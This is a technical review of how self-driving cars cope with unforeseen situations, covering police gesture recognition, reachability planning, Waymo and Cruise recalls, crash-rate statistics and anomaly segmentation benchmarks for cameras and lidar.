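*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) distinguishes what a person intends to do (self-intention) from what the person intends somebody else to do (cross-intention). Forecasters estimate self-intention, so they miss the cross-intention that a gesture expresses. To follow a gesture, a car has to work out what the movement means, whom it addresses and whether the person has the authority to give the order. For example, an officer may halt one driver with her left hand while waving another through with her right.

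A self-driving car has to judge from the whole scene who has authority over traffic. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out that officers can overrule traffic lights and send cars through lanes that are normally off limits, and that human drivers recognise this authority from uniforms, flashing lights, barricades and eye contact. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars over how they handled hand-directed junctions and closed freeway lanes.

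Supervised learning suits part of the task quite well. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) trains a network to recognise the eight official hand signals of Chinese traffic police, plus "no gesture". Pose software locates 17 points on the officer's body in each video frame, and the network classifies about two seconds of movement at a time, giving less weight to points located with low confidence. Training includes an extra penalty for mistaking "stop" for a command to move.

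The network classified 93% of 16,758 test windows correctly, although always answering "no gesture" would have scored 57%. It was weakest on the "stop" signal, missing about 9% of those windows, nearly always by reporting no gesture. Its average score across the categories was 92 out of 100 on the full test set, but 81 in a low-light test on three videos. It can give only nine answers, which don't include a construction worker's improvised wave or a signal meant for another driver.

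Vision-language models could in principle interpret gestures that no one has listed. Bossen and colleagues tested three such models on eight short clips of one actor in front of a white wall, one or two metres from the camera. The models had no training on these gestures and had to choose among nine meanings. They scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Descriptions written by licensed drivers scored 0.70. One model answered "stop" for 56 of 62 segments, and another answered "hail" for 53.

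The test was too small to support firm conclusions. Each segment had eight frames, covering about a quarter of a second, while some gestures lasted several seconds. The human describers also had the advantage of knowing the whole clip and its title. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card and are now old. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) still calls this kind of gesture reading "not yet sufficiently reliable", but it relies on the same pilot datasets, so it adds little independent evidence.

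Better tests will need more recordings of real pedestrians. *Gesture Matters* (2026) notes that existing collections contain few of them and consist largely of simulated scenes or body poses. Explicit signals are also uncommon in ordinary traffic. Bossen and colleagues cite a finding that pedestrians communicate explicitly in only 2.7% of road crossings.

### Planning for what is physically possible

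A car may not need to predict what people will do if it can work out everywhere they could be. After $t$ seconds, someone with a top speed of $u$ can be no further than $ut$ from where they started, whatever they intend. Reachability analysis computes the region each road user could reach, and the planner keeps the car out of these regions or ensures that it can stop before entering one. Jaywalkers and children chasing balls need no special treatment because, apart from the assumed top speed, the calculation doesn't depend on what kind of road user someone is, where they want to go or whether they are at a crossing.

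The Tempe crash gives some support to relying less on forecasts of intention. Volvo simulated how the SUV's factory emergency braking system, which acts only when a collision is close, would have responded. The system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these are best-case figures.

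A strict guarantee is much more demanding than a last-second brake. Take a car of length $L$ that travels at speed $v$, reacts after $\tau$ seconds and brakes at $a$. Once it is too close to stop before reaching a pedestrian's line, it has to get past before the pedestrian can step into its path. At worst, that takes

$$\tau + \frac{v}{2a} + \frac{L}{v}$$

seconds. With a 5-metre car, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the smallest possible value is about 1.7 seconds, at 19 mph. Driving faster lengthens the braking distance, and driving slower lengthens the time spent passing. Someone who runs at 5 metres per second covers 8.5 metres in 1.7 seconds. Unless it can swerve or accelerate, the car can't pass anyone who stands closer than that at any speed, and on most city streets the pavement is closer.

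Engineers can loosen the bound by assuming that people on the pavement won't suddenly sprint into traffic. This makes driving possible again, but it relies on an assumption about normal behaviour, which the method was supposed to avoid. Hidden people make the problem harder, because a strict planner has to allow for a child behind every parked van.

Overcaution also harms people outside the car. Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of robotaxis that stopped when they were unsure what to do. San Francisco's transport agency described repeated unplanned stops in traffic lanes that held up buses and trams, and in Austin a robotaxi reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in 2026. The reports don't show how often this happens, but they do show why stopping is a poor response when an officer is waving the car out of the way.

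A compromise is to plan for ordinary behaviour and a few dangerous possibilities at once. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) notes that prediction models underestimate the probability of rare, dangerous behaviour. It trains a model on normal driving, then steers some of the predictions towards behaviour that would make the planner's proposed path dangerous. The planner can then allow for another driver cutting in, but need not treat every nearby car as a certain threat. However, the dangerous predictions still come from a model trained on normal driving, so they may not include an action unlike anything in its data.

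## How often do unforeseen situations defeat cars on the road?

Nobody publishes a count of the times a self-driving car has met something missing from its training data. In the United States, the closest substitutes are the recall reports that manufacturers must write and file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, and the cars mostly stay in service. In the four Waymo reports discussed below, the field for the cause is blank or marked "not reported", so the only explanation is the company's own description of the defect.

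Most of the public cases involve Waymo. It runs the country's leading driverless service, with over half a million trips a week. It has had more chances to fail, so the number of cases doesn't show that its cars are worse than others.

### Waymo's recalls

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars met | Part at fault, as far as Waymo's account shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Chains, gates and similar barriers | Recognition or response, not separated |
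| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Prediction, then the planner's priorities |
| Spring 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | Planner |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Recognition, the planner's priorities, or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | Unclear; no final remedy yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police directing traffic by hand | Apparently, keeping track of an instruction |

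Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them to how its cars detected or responded to the object, without separating the two. A chain across a driveway may return very few laser points, so a recognition failure is plausible. But a car could also detect a gate and wrongly expect it to open. Two earlier Waymo recalls, mentioned in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), have clearer causes. One concerned how the cars responded to poles, and the other concerned a wrong prediction of how a towed vehicle would move.

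Waymo's school-bus recall was mainly due to a prediction failure. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The car had evidently recognised the bus, since it had stopped or slowed for it, so more labelled pictures of school buses would not have helped.

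Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions from this fault, and it finished updating the fleet on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB is investigating another from 12 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes an Austin case in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

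It isn't clear how much the update helped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas NHTSA had almost a year after the update to collect incidents, and the fleet was growing. Most incidents could therefore fall after the update even if they had become several times rarer. Still, the incidents after the update show that it did not end the problem.

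The flood recall followed a planner failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo had no software fix ready, so it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

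Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the construction-zone recall to cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In Phoenix, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway works, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into lanes where work was under way.

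Traffic cones are familiar objects, but a detector can draw a perfect box around every cone without representing that a row of them closes a lane. Waymo's update was meant to improve recognition of coned-off zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

### California's freeway order

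On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo tried to pass police patrol cars conducting a traffic break in San Francisco. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, often so crews can clear the road ahead. The Waymo briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked it.

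California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the new incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. The order stands until Waymo shows that its fixes work. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

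The closed-lane recall followed within days. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until it has a remedy.

The other November recall concerns police hand signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then lost sight of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, reports that the car stopped at the officer's signal on 8 May 2026, then moved off into the path of another vehicle after crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer and the junction looked clear. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces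 a crash report to NHTSA that probably describes the same collision, although NHTSA has redacted the exact day. That report puts the collision in Austin at 8 mph and states that an officer had directed the other driver into the junction and that nobody reported an injury.

If AutoSpies' account is right, the car recognized the gesture but dropped the instruction when traffic hid the officer. This resembles the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Waymo finished updating its fleet for hand signals on 6 November.

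In a case similar to the example of the ball and the child, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, which a careful driver would take as a reason to slow down. Its investigation had not established whether the car should have done more, and a good human driver can also have a collision of this kind.

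Few of these cases involve an object that a detector could not have a category for, though chains are perhaps the best candidate. School buses, cones and police officers are all familiar, and the cars misjudged what the object meant at that moment or which of two rules should take priority. The recalls probably understate failures to detect strange objects, because a car that runs over debris it never noticed, without damage, may leave nothing to report. Still, they are little evidence that a better object detector would have prevented most of Waymo's known failures.

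### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had a comparable failure in March 2023, when one of its cars drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car had detected both sections of the bus, then lost sight of the front one. Its software relied too much on the hidden section and kept predicting the rear's movement from where it expected the front to go, even though the rear was in plain view and slowing down. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles. Waymo's car in Austin seems to have made the opposite error and stopped accounting for something it could no longer detect.

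A far worse case followed on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Cruise's collision-detection software did not identify that she was under the car and wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Its programmed response to a side collision was to pull out of traffic. That rule is normally sensible, but here the car dragged her about 20 feet towards the kerb, making her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change the response.

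Tesla's driverless Cybercab is too new to have a useful record. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* mentions that NHTSA opened an investigation one day after the vehicle launched in Austin.

### Waymo's crash rate

Studies of crash rates are much more favourable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The researchers work for Waymo, and the figure for serious injury or death has a wide margin of error because it is based on only a handful of crashes.

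The choice of baseline matters because companies must report even minor crashes of driverless cars, while many human drivers don't report small collisions to the police. The researchers therefore had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported.

Insurance claims avoid part of this problem. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers insured by Swiss Re. Over the same distance, human drivers would have produced about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims, while Waymo had 9 and 2. Waymo employees wrote the study with Swiss Re staff, so it is not fully independent either, although the baseline came from the insurer.

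Waymo has since made similar claims based on more miles. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company says it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, which is equivalent to the 92% reduction. Rivers quotes a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. That analysis is independent of Waymo, but it compares the company's crash rate with its own earlier rate, not with that of human drivers.

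The differences in the two studies are so large that a moderately wrong baseline would not erase them. Waymo's cars very probably crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Neither study can show the same for freeways, because Waymo began public freeway rides only in November 2025. Both studies also predate the software release that caused the school-bus failures.

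### A low average with bad exceptions

A crash rate averages over everything a car meets, in proportion to how often it meets it. Suppose that a car encounters situation $k$ at a rate of $f_k$ times per mile, handles it wrongly in a share $q_k$ of cases, and injures someone in a share $h_k$ of those failures. Its injury rate per mile is then

$$R = \sum_k f_k \, q_k \, h_k$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a situation comes up once in 100,000 miles, and that the car fails half the time, with one injury for every 200 failures. Over 200 million miles, the fleet would meet the situation 2,000 times, fail 1,000 times and injure five people. If the fleet had one injury crash per million miles overall, it would have 200 in total, and this situation would account for only 2.5% of them. A modest reduction in ordinary junction crashes would more than offset these injuries in the average, even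 if the car still failed half the time in that situation.

Waymo, for example, had 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days, or about one per 260,000 trips at half a million trips a week. But most trips don't go near a closed freeway lane, and nobody can calculate $q_k$, presumably the number California's regulator cares about most, without knowing how many do.

Crash studies also miss many of these failures because the car hit nothing. Other people prevent some of the harm. Police officers blocked the car that tried to pass the traffic break, and a construction worker who jumps aside prevents a crash. It is hard to say whether $h_k$ would stay as low with ten times as many cars on the road.

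A human driver's misunderstanding usually affects one car, but all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one error can affect many of them. That may be why seven Waymo cars entered the Bay Area roadworks on a single day. The comparison with people is still relevant, because human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo considered how often they do so before it decided on the recall. A fair comparison would need the rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

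### What failure-free miles can prove

Statisticians have a simple rule for a failure that has not happened yet. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $N$ miles is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

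By the rule of three, if cars drive a million miles without a failure, their true failure rate could still be as high as three per million miles, at 95% confidence. More miles without a failure would lower this bound but never bring it to zero.

Estimating the rate of a rare outcome, such as a death, requires a great many miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than a US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has published lessons from more than 200 million driverless miles. If a fleet drove 200 million miles without a fatal crash, that would show with the same confidence only that its rate was no higher than 1.5 per 100 million. A single death would raise the required distance further.

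The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, and the first school-bus failure of the type that later led to a recall occurred that September. If an analyst had counted 100 million miles without such a failure, the rule would have given an upper bound of 3 per 100 million. The new release then led to 12 citations in under two months. Even if the fleet drove 20 million miles in that time (a guess), the citations alone come to 60 per 100 million miles, or 20 times the bound calculated from miles driven on earlier software.

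Counting only the miles driven since the latest release is more cautious, but it discards most of the evidence. If a type of failure never occurs in 20 million miles, the upper bound on its rate is 15 per 100 million miles. The same difficulty arises when cars enter new cities or freeways. Waymo's tens of millions of miles on city streets could provide little evidence of how its cars would handle a traffic break. It also arises when a failure affects several cars at once, since ten cars that drive past the same cones on the same night are not ten independent tests.

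### Estimating how much remains unseen

The rule of three needs a named failure to count. It can't help with the question of how many kinds of object a fleet has yet to meet. For that, statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as

$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

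where $n$ is the number of observations so far and $n_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 odd objects, and 400 of them are of kinds seen only once, such as a single bathtub. The chance that the next odd object will be of a new kind is then about 400/10,000, or 4%. This is because if an entry picked at random from the log had arrived last, it would have been new only if no other entry were of its kind, which is true of 400 of the 10,000.

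If the fleet logs an odd object once in 1,000 miles, a 4% chance that the object is of a new kind means a new kind about every 25,000 miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would initially meet about 40 new kinds a week. The estimate falls as the log grows, but possibly quite slowly. If another 10,000 objects doubled the log and raised the number of kinds seen once to 600, the estimate would be 600/20,000, or 3%, which is only a quarter lower.

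The estimate depends on how "kind" is defined. An ostrich is a new kind of object if every species counts separately, but not if all animals count as one kind, so narrower definitions raise the probability of meeting something new. A sensible definition would group objects that the car can treat the same way. The estimate also doesn't measure danger, because it counts a new kind of balloon and a new kind of steel beam equally.

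The log contains only objects that the car's software or a person noticed. If a detector misses flat debris and nobody reviews the recording, the debris adds nothing to either $n_1$ or $n$. Poor perception can therefore make the estimate look reassuring. The calculation also works for odd actions, but it is harder to decide whether two actions are of the same kind, and a person may have to notice that a recorded action was odd.

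### How ISO 21448 deals with unknown hazards

A developer can't wait until it has seen every possible situation, so it has to decide how much it can accept not knowing. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, provides a process for this. It covers dangers that arise when everything works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. Malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a faulty chip, are covered by an older standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 calls the weakness in the design a "functional insufficiency" and the circumstance that exposes it a "triggering condition". In Waymo's flood case, the insufficiency was that the car slowed but didn't stop, and the triggering condition was deep water on a high-speed road.

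The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Change the design or restrict where the car drives, then test again | Search for these scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Not hazardous | Keep them safe when the design changes | No remedy needed |

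Engineers can't write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of, but they can search for such scenarios by driving long distances on varied roads, combining conditions at random in simulation and studying how each sensor could be fooled. Once they find a hazardous scenario, it becomes a known one that they can work on. The search continues after the cars go into service. Waymo found its first school-bus failure through field monitoring, although its filing doesn't mention ISO 21448. Waymo's flood restrictions illustrate the other permitted response, which is to keep the car out of a situation it can't handle.

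Before releasing a car, the developer sets a criterion for acceptable risk, such as causing no more harm than human drivers do, and then a validation target, such as a number of hours or miles without a hazardous event. The rule of three can convert the criterion into a target, and the Good–Turing estimate can help the developer judge whether the search is still finding many new scenarios. ISO 21448 sets no universal limit on the remaining risk, so two developers could both follow it and stop searching at quite different points. Following it also cannot prove that few unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

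Developers monitoring a fleet also have to find a few seconds of trouble in recordings of millions of miles of driving. A collision or a police citation makes those seconds easy to find, but only after the car has failed on a public road. Developers could find many more cases, and find them earlier, if a car's networks reliably signaled when the scene was unlike their training data.

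## Can a supervised network tell that it does not know?

A network trained on a fixed set of categories can give some warning that an object fits none of them. It computes a score for each known category at every pixel, and these scores tend to be lower or more evenly spread on an unfamiliar object, such as a ladder, than on a car. Anomaly segmentation turns them into a novelty score and flags each pixel or laser point whose novelty score exceeds a threshold. On photographs, the best systems catch 95% of the pixels on unknown objects while wrongly flagging about 2% of the normal ones. Lidar systems do much worse, and even a 2% rate would produce more false alarms than a car could brake for.

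The simplest novelty score subtracts the maximum softmax probability from one:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability of category $k$ at pixel $x$. The mattress from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, scores 0.34. A pixel on the edge of a kerb, where the network gives road and pavement 0.5 each, scores 0.5, so the ordinary kerb is rated as more novel than the mattress. Any threshold low enough to catch the mattress also flags the outlines of ordinary things throughout the image, and softmax overconfidence can push the mattress's score even lower.

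### Average precision and FPR95

Researchers judge a novelty score by how well it ranks unknown pixels above normal ones. At a given threshold, recall is the share of unknown pixels that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are unknown. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. If the thresholds, from strictest to loosest, give recalls $R_i$ and precisions $P_i$, then

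$$\text{AP} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\, P_i$$

Average precision (AP) is 100% for a perfect ranking and roughly equal to the share of unknown pixels in the test images for a random one. Because that share varies between benchmarks, the same AP can be impressive on one and poor on another.

FPR95 describes a single threshold, the one at which the system catches 95% of the unknown pixels. It is the share of normal pixels that the system wrongly flags at that threshold:

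$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{\text{normal pixels flagged}}{\text{all normal pixels}}$$

The maximum softmax probability does badly on both average precision (AP), where higher is better, and FPR95, where lower is better. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists an AP of 20.6% and an FPR95 of 68.4% for this score on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs of unexpected objects on or near roads. A car that relied on the score to catch 95% of unknown pixels would also raise false alarms on more than two thirds of the other pixels.

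### Energy scores and pasted-in objects

The energy score uses the raw scores $z_k$ instead of the probabilities:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

High energy means every category fits badly. The mattress's raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give an energy of −2.42. If all three were ten lower, the energy would rise to 7.58, but the softmax probabilities would stay the same. A simpler version, the max-logit score, uses only the largest raw score.

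Raw scores (logits) keep information that softmax discards, but ordinary training does not require them to be low on unknown objects. Yan and Elger list an AP of 24.4% for max-logit on RoadAnomaly, which is barely better than softmax's.

Engineers can add that requirement by training the network on examples of unknown objects. They cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, paste them into Cityscapes street scenes, and train the network to give the pasted pixels a high novelty score. PEBAL, one such method, uses energy as the score. They hope that a network trained to flag a pasted zebra as unknown will also flag a real ladder.

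This training can damage ordinary perception. When Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) applied PEBAL to a newer segmentation network in *RbA*, the average overlap between the network's masks for the 19 known categories and the correct masks fell from 82.3% to 75.3%.

### Regions that every category rejects

RbA, short for "rejected by all", builds on Mask2Former, a network that divides an image into regions and classifies each region as a whole. Mask2Former has a set of queries, which are learned vectors. Query $n$ produces a mask $M_n(x)$, which is close to 1 inside its region and close to 0 outside, and a probability $P_{n,k}$ for each category. Together the queries vote for category $k$ at pixel $x$:

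$$L_k(x) = \sum_n P_{n,k}\, M_n(x)$$

The novelty score is high when no category gets a substantial vote:

$$\text{RbA}(x) = -\sum_k \tanh\big(L_k(x)\big)$$

The function tanh keeps each term between 0 and 1. A pixel in the middle of the road, with one vote of 1.0, scores −0.76. A kerb pixel, with votes of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement, scores −0.92, so it looks even less novel than the road. A mattress pixel, with only two votes of 0.05, scores −0.10 and stands out. Max-logit would place the kerb about halfway between the road and the mattress, which causes false alarms along boundaries.

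The method relies on each query specialising in one category. Nazir Nayal and colleagues tested this by leaving only one query on at a time. Most categories kept their accuracy, but rare ones such as trains, trucks and buses lost some, so the queries for those categories still depend on one another.

RbA reached an AP of 78.5% and an FPR95 of 11.8% on RoadAnomaly without any pasted objects. The researchers then trained 0.21% of the network's parameters on objects from 300 COCO images, with the loss

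$$\sum_{x \in \Omega_{\text{out}}} \max\big(0,\ \alpha - \text{RbA}(x)\big)^2$$

where $\Omega_{\text{out}}$ is the set of pasted pixels and $\alpha = 5$. This loss shrinks as the known categories' votes for a pasted pixel fall. AP rose to 85.4%, FPR95 fell to 6.9%, and the overlap for known categories stayed at 82.2%.

Much of the improvement comes from the region-based network, Mask2Former. When Nazir Nayal and colleagues moved PEBAL to it, PEBAL's average precision on RoadAnomaly rose from 44.4% to 79.0%. Plain max-logit reached 77.3% on the same network. RbA's own formula mainly reduced false alarms.

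### Benchmarks and best results

For each benchmark, the table gives the highest AP and the lowest FPR95 reported in several recent papers. The two figures often belong to different systems.

| Benchmark | Material behind the figures | Highest AP | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 100 street images with mostly small objects on the road | 93.55% (PixOOD) | 0.54% (PixOOD) |
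| Fishyscapes Static | 30 Cityscapes images with pasted-in objects | 97.97% (LARAD) | 0.04% (LARAD) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, AnomalyTrack | 100 images with objects of various sizes anywhere in the scene | 96.59% (LARAD) | 1.98% (UNO) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, ObstacleTrack | 412 images with small objects on the road, 85 of them at night or in bad weather | 95.29% (MultiShiftSeg) | 0.05% (OoDDINO with RbA) |
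| RoadAnomaly | 60 images from the web | 96.39% (PixOOD) | 2.11% (OoDDINO with RbA) |
| DriveOSS | 3,759 lidar frames from 16 real scenes | 12.57% (M4F3D with RbA) | 32.66% (LIDO) |

Most of the camera figures come from *LARAD*, in which Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) compare their own system with earlier ones. The camera benchmarks all count an object as unknown if it falls outside the 19 Cityscapes categories. SegmentMeIfYouCan's test labels are secret, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test. DriveOSS, from October 2026, has 52 real scenes recorded with six cameras and a lidar, in daylight, at night and in rain and snow. Nineteen scenes contain only known categories, and the other 33 include unknown objects.

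RoadAnomaly shows the spread between methods. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, ranked twelve results on it, including these eight:

| Method | Basis of the novelty score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OoDDINO | Another method's pixel scores, adjusted with detected boxes | 95.21% | 2.11% |
| RbA | Regions that every category rejects | 90.28% | 4.92% |
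| DOoD | A small generative model of normal image features | 89.10% | 8.80% |
| cDNP | Distance to the nearest stored features of normal scenes | 85.60% | 9.80% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Softmax scores for whole regions | 79.70% | 13.45% |
| RPL | An added module trained on pasted-in objects | 71.61% | 17.74% |
| InternImage-L, the paper's own method | Clusters of pixels with low raw scores | 50.02% | 61.55% |
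| PEBAL | Energy, trained on pasted-in objects | 45.10% | 44.58% |

The top result in the ranking is correct but incomplete. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.21% and 2.11% for OoDDINO added to RbA, but 87.13% and 4.78% for OoDDINO added to RPL. The RbA paper gives 85.42% and 6.92%, which are worse than the figures in the ranking, and Laith Nayal and colleagues don't explain the difference.

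Their own method sorts an image's features into five clusters and marks a cluster as unknown if more than 30% of its pixels have a top raw score below 1.5. It needs no training beyond that of the underlying segmentation network. Its FPR95 was poor, but cDNP, which the ranking also lists as training-free, did far better, so such methods don't have to fail.

### Why lidar results are worse

Part of the gap in AP between cameras and lidar arises because AP depends on how common unknown objects are in the data. Suppose a system catches 95% of unknown pixels and wrongly flags 2.11% of normal ones. If 5% of all pixels are unknown, about 70% of its alarms are correct. If only 0.045% are unknown, about 2% are correct, even though the system separates unknown from normal equally well. The 0.045% figure comes from STU, a lidar benchmark with 87,499 unknown points among 194 million.

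FPR95, which doesn't depend on how common unknown objects are, is also much worse for lidar. LIDO, which compares each point's features with those of the known categories, had the best FPR95 on DriveOSS, 32.66%, but an AP of only 4.44%. The system with the highest AP, 12.57%, had an FPR95 of 100%, so catching 95% of the unknown points would mean flagging practically every point. Lidar also records less detail. A scan in STU has about 100,000 scored points, of which a small object may account for only a handful, while a Cityscapes image has about two million pixels.

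Methods that work on images don't transfer reliably to lidar. Yan and colleagues applied RbA to several lidar networks in DriveOSS. With one network, RbA ranked an unknown point above a normal one in 90% of pairs, compared with 26% for softmax. With another, RbA did so in 51% of pairs, compared with 79% for softmax.

The best lidar figures come from STU. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) starts from LIDO and adds images from eight cameras, but lets the images change each point's features by at most a tenth of their size. AP rose from 27.5% to 35.7%, and FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 10.6%. Most of the fall in FPR95 came from adapting the lidar network to STU's ordinary training scenes, which had brought it down to 12.9% before the images were added.

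An FPR95 of 10.6% still means 20.55 million wrongly flagged points in 1,960 scans, or about 10,500 per scan. The average scan has about 45 points on unknown objects, so only one flagged point in 250 is on an unknown object.

### 44,000 false pixels per image

The best camera result also produces many alarms. An image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, the size used in Cityscapes, has 2,097,152 pixels. If the whole image shows normal road and surroundings, an FPR95 of 2.11% gives

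$$2{,}097{,}152 \times 0.0211 \approx 44{,}000$$

wrongly flagged pixels. At ten images per second, that is 440,000 a second. The true number on an ordinary drive could be lower or higher, because the 2.11% comes from 60 unusual photographs. With OoDDINO's 0.05% from ObstacleTrack, the same calculation gives about 1,000 pixels.

The effect on the car depends on how these pixels are arranged. If all 44,000 formed a single square, it would be about 210 pixels wide and look like a large obstacle. If they were scattered singly, software could remove them as noise by discarding small groups of pixels. But this filter would also remove distant debris, which may cover only a few dozen pixels.

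OoDDINO uses a detector pretrained on captioned images to draw boxes around likely unknown objects. A small network then sets one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for those outside, so a signal too weak to count on empty road can still count as part of an object inside a box.

Liu and colleagues also tried treating everything outside the detector's boxes as normal. This raised RPL's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly from 17.7% to 28.5%, because objects the detector missed could no longer trigger an alarm. With adjustable thresholds, the rate fell to 12.6%, and the full system, which also feeds uncertainty maps into the detector, reached 4.8%.

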